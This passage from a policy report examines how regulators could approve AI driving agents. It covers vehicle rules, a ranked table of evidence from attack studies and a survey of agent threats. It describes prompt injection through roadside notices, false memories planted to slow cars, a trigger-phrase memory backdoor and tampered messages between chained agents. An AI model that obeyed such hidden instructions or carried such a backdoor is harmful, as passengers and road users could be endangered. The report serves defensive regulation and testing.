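A safety case could suit an agent well because it lets a manufacturer combine several kinds of evidence when no single test can show that the system is safe. But the rules exclude driver-assistance systems, so they don't apply to a car with a conversational assistant and a human driver. The safety case also concerns the "dynamic driving task", which SAE defines to exclude planning trips and choosing destinations. If authorities read the rules the same way, a robotaxi could meet them even if an attacker sent it to the wrong address, as long as it drove there without error. Only Regulation 155 would then apply to the attack.

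The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has little direct effect on approved vehicles. Most of its requirements for high-risk AI apply to cars only through vehicle law, and the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act treats aircraft, railways and marine equipment in much the same way.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It deals mainly with faults and shortcomings in AI components, so a vehicle maker would still need ISO/SAE 21434 to address deliberate attacks. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several other countries issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as railway controls and port machinery. The agencies advise operators to keep people overseeing the AI and to plan for its failure,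 but the principles are not legally binding.

### Ranking the evidence

An approval authority needs to know whether an attack can make a whole vehicle do harm. The studies of AI agents in transport get only part of the way there. This table runs from the least direct evidence to the most direct:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What an authority could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scoring | Eslami and Yu's severity ratings | Which threats to examine first |
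| Single images or requests | Burbano and colleagues' street scenes | Whether an attack can change a model's answer |
| Recorded drives | Long and Li's false functions | Whether a misled agent plans a wrong path |
| Closed-loop simulation | Burbano and colleagues' simulated drone landings | Whether the vehicle acts on the error |
| Small vehicles | Ling and colleagues' ground vehicle | Whether the attack survives real cameras and lighting |
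| Full-size vehicles on a test track | No published attack on a driving agent, as far as is known | Whether the brakes and safety check prevent harm |
| Field data | Curry's account of Subaru, which involved no AI agent | What attackers do and how much harm results |

The order reflects how close each kind of evidence comes to real harm, not how good the studies are. A careful simulation can be more informative than a careless test on a small robot. For example, Burbano and colleagues' tests with a robotic car used photographs, so they reveal less about a moving vehicle than the same team's simulated landings.

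Field data includes only attacks that someone noticed, so a false memory that makes cars drive slowly might never appear in it. It also can't help with the first approval, because the cars are not on the road yet.

Baek and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a model's answer, attacks that change an agent's goal, plan or chosen action, and attacks that cause a verified effect outside the agent. This distinction is useful for interpreting the success rates in all these studies. The false 45 km/h note changed the agent's plan but had no verified effect on traffic, because no car moved. Benchmarks often use the term "attack success rate" for any of these outcomes, so an authority that compared two rates without checking the definitions could easily rank the systems wrongly.

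### How much of the threat list has been tested

The same survey, from September 2026, shows that experimental evidence is limited even outside transport. Baek and colleagues sort the known threats into 32 families, but the 22 studies of attacks on working agents that they examined closely concentrate on a few of these. The survey doesn't count how many families have had a convincing test, and the count can't be worked out from its labels, because a family can include several attacks with very different amounts of evidence.

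Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven tested a defence. Chen and colleagues' memory attack, one of the 22, included a research driving agent among its targets. None of the other studies appears to involve a vehicle.

Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of them for single agents. Only one, SafeAgentBench, involves physical actions. Its 750 tasks, set in a simulated environment, test how agents handle hazardous plans. These tests are relevant to safety, but an agent that refuses an openly dangerous request might still obey an instruction hidden in a roadside notice.

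Results for one arrangement of agents may not apply to another. In one study that the survey covers, agents that passed work along a chain were particularly vulnerable to someone altering their messages. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked private data the least. Eslami and Yu's vehicle design is a short chain, so on this evidence it could be vulnerable to altered messages but comparatively resistant to data leaks. An authority would have to test the arrangement in the actual car.

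The survey's counts leave out attack studies that published none of their materials, including any tests that carmakers kept private. An approval authority may see those private results, which is one advantage it has over outside researchers.

### What an authority could ask for

Before the first test, the maker would have to define exactly what it wants approved. Baek and colleagues recommend recording the model version and settings, the prompts, the tools and permissions, the initial memory contents and how the agents are connected. Two cars with identical software could otherwise give different results because only one has last week's trips in memory.

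The tests should include attackers who know about the defences and can adapt to them, and should state the limits on those attackers' time and access. Torres and colleagues got encouraging results for memory screening, but their attackers didn't know about it. The maker should also report how much delay the defences add and how often they block ordinary requests, since an agent that refuses everything would pass any attack test.

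Some tests have to continue after the hostile message is gone. AgentLAB, one of the benchmarks in the survey, plants false memories in one phase and tries to exploit them in a later one. A vehicle version could plant a false memory on one trip, restart the car and measure its speed in traffic on the next. Chen and colleagues' attack barely changed accuracy until a trigger phrase appeared, so a clean result on ordinary trips would not rule out such an attack.

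The maker would also need to show that the system can recover from a compromise. Baek and colleagues list revoking credentials, isolating the compromised agent and restoring memory to an earlier state as recovery measures. Each measure has to work either while the car is moving or after it has stopped somewhere safe.

Regulation 155 requires approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after production of a vehicle type ends, but companies often withdraw commercial AI models within a few years. An investigator might therefore have complete records of the original tests but be unable to repeat them. A manufacturer could avoid this by keeping a copy of the model or requiring its supplier to keep one for as long as the vehicles are on the road.
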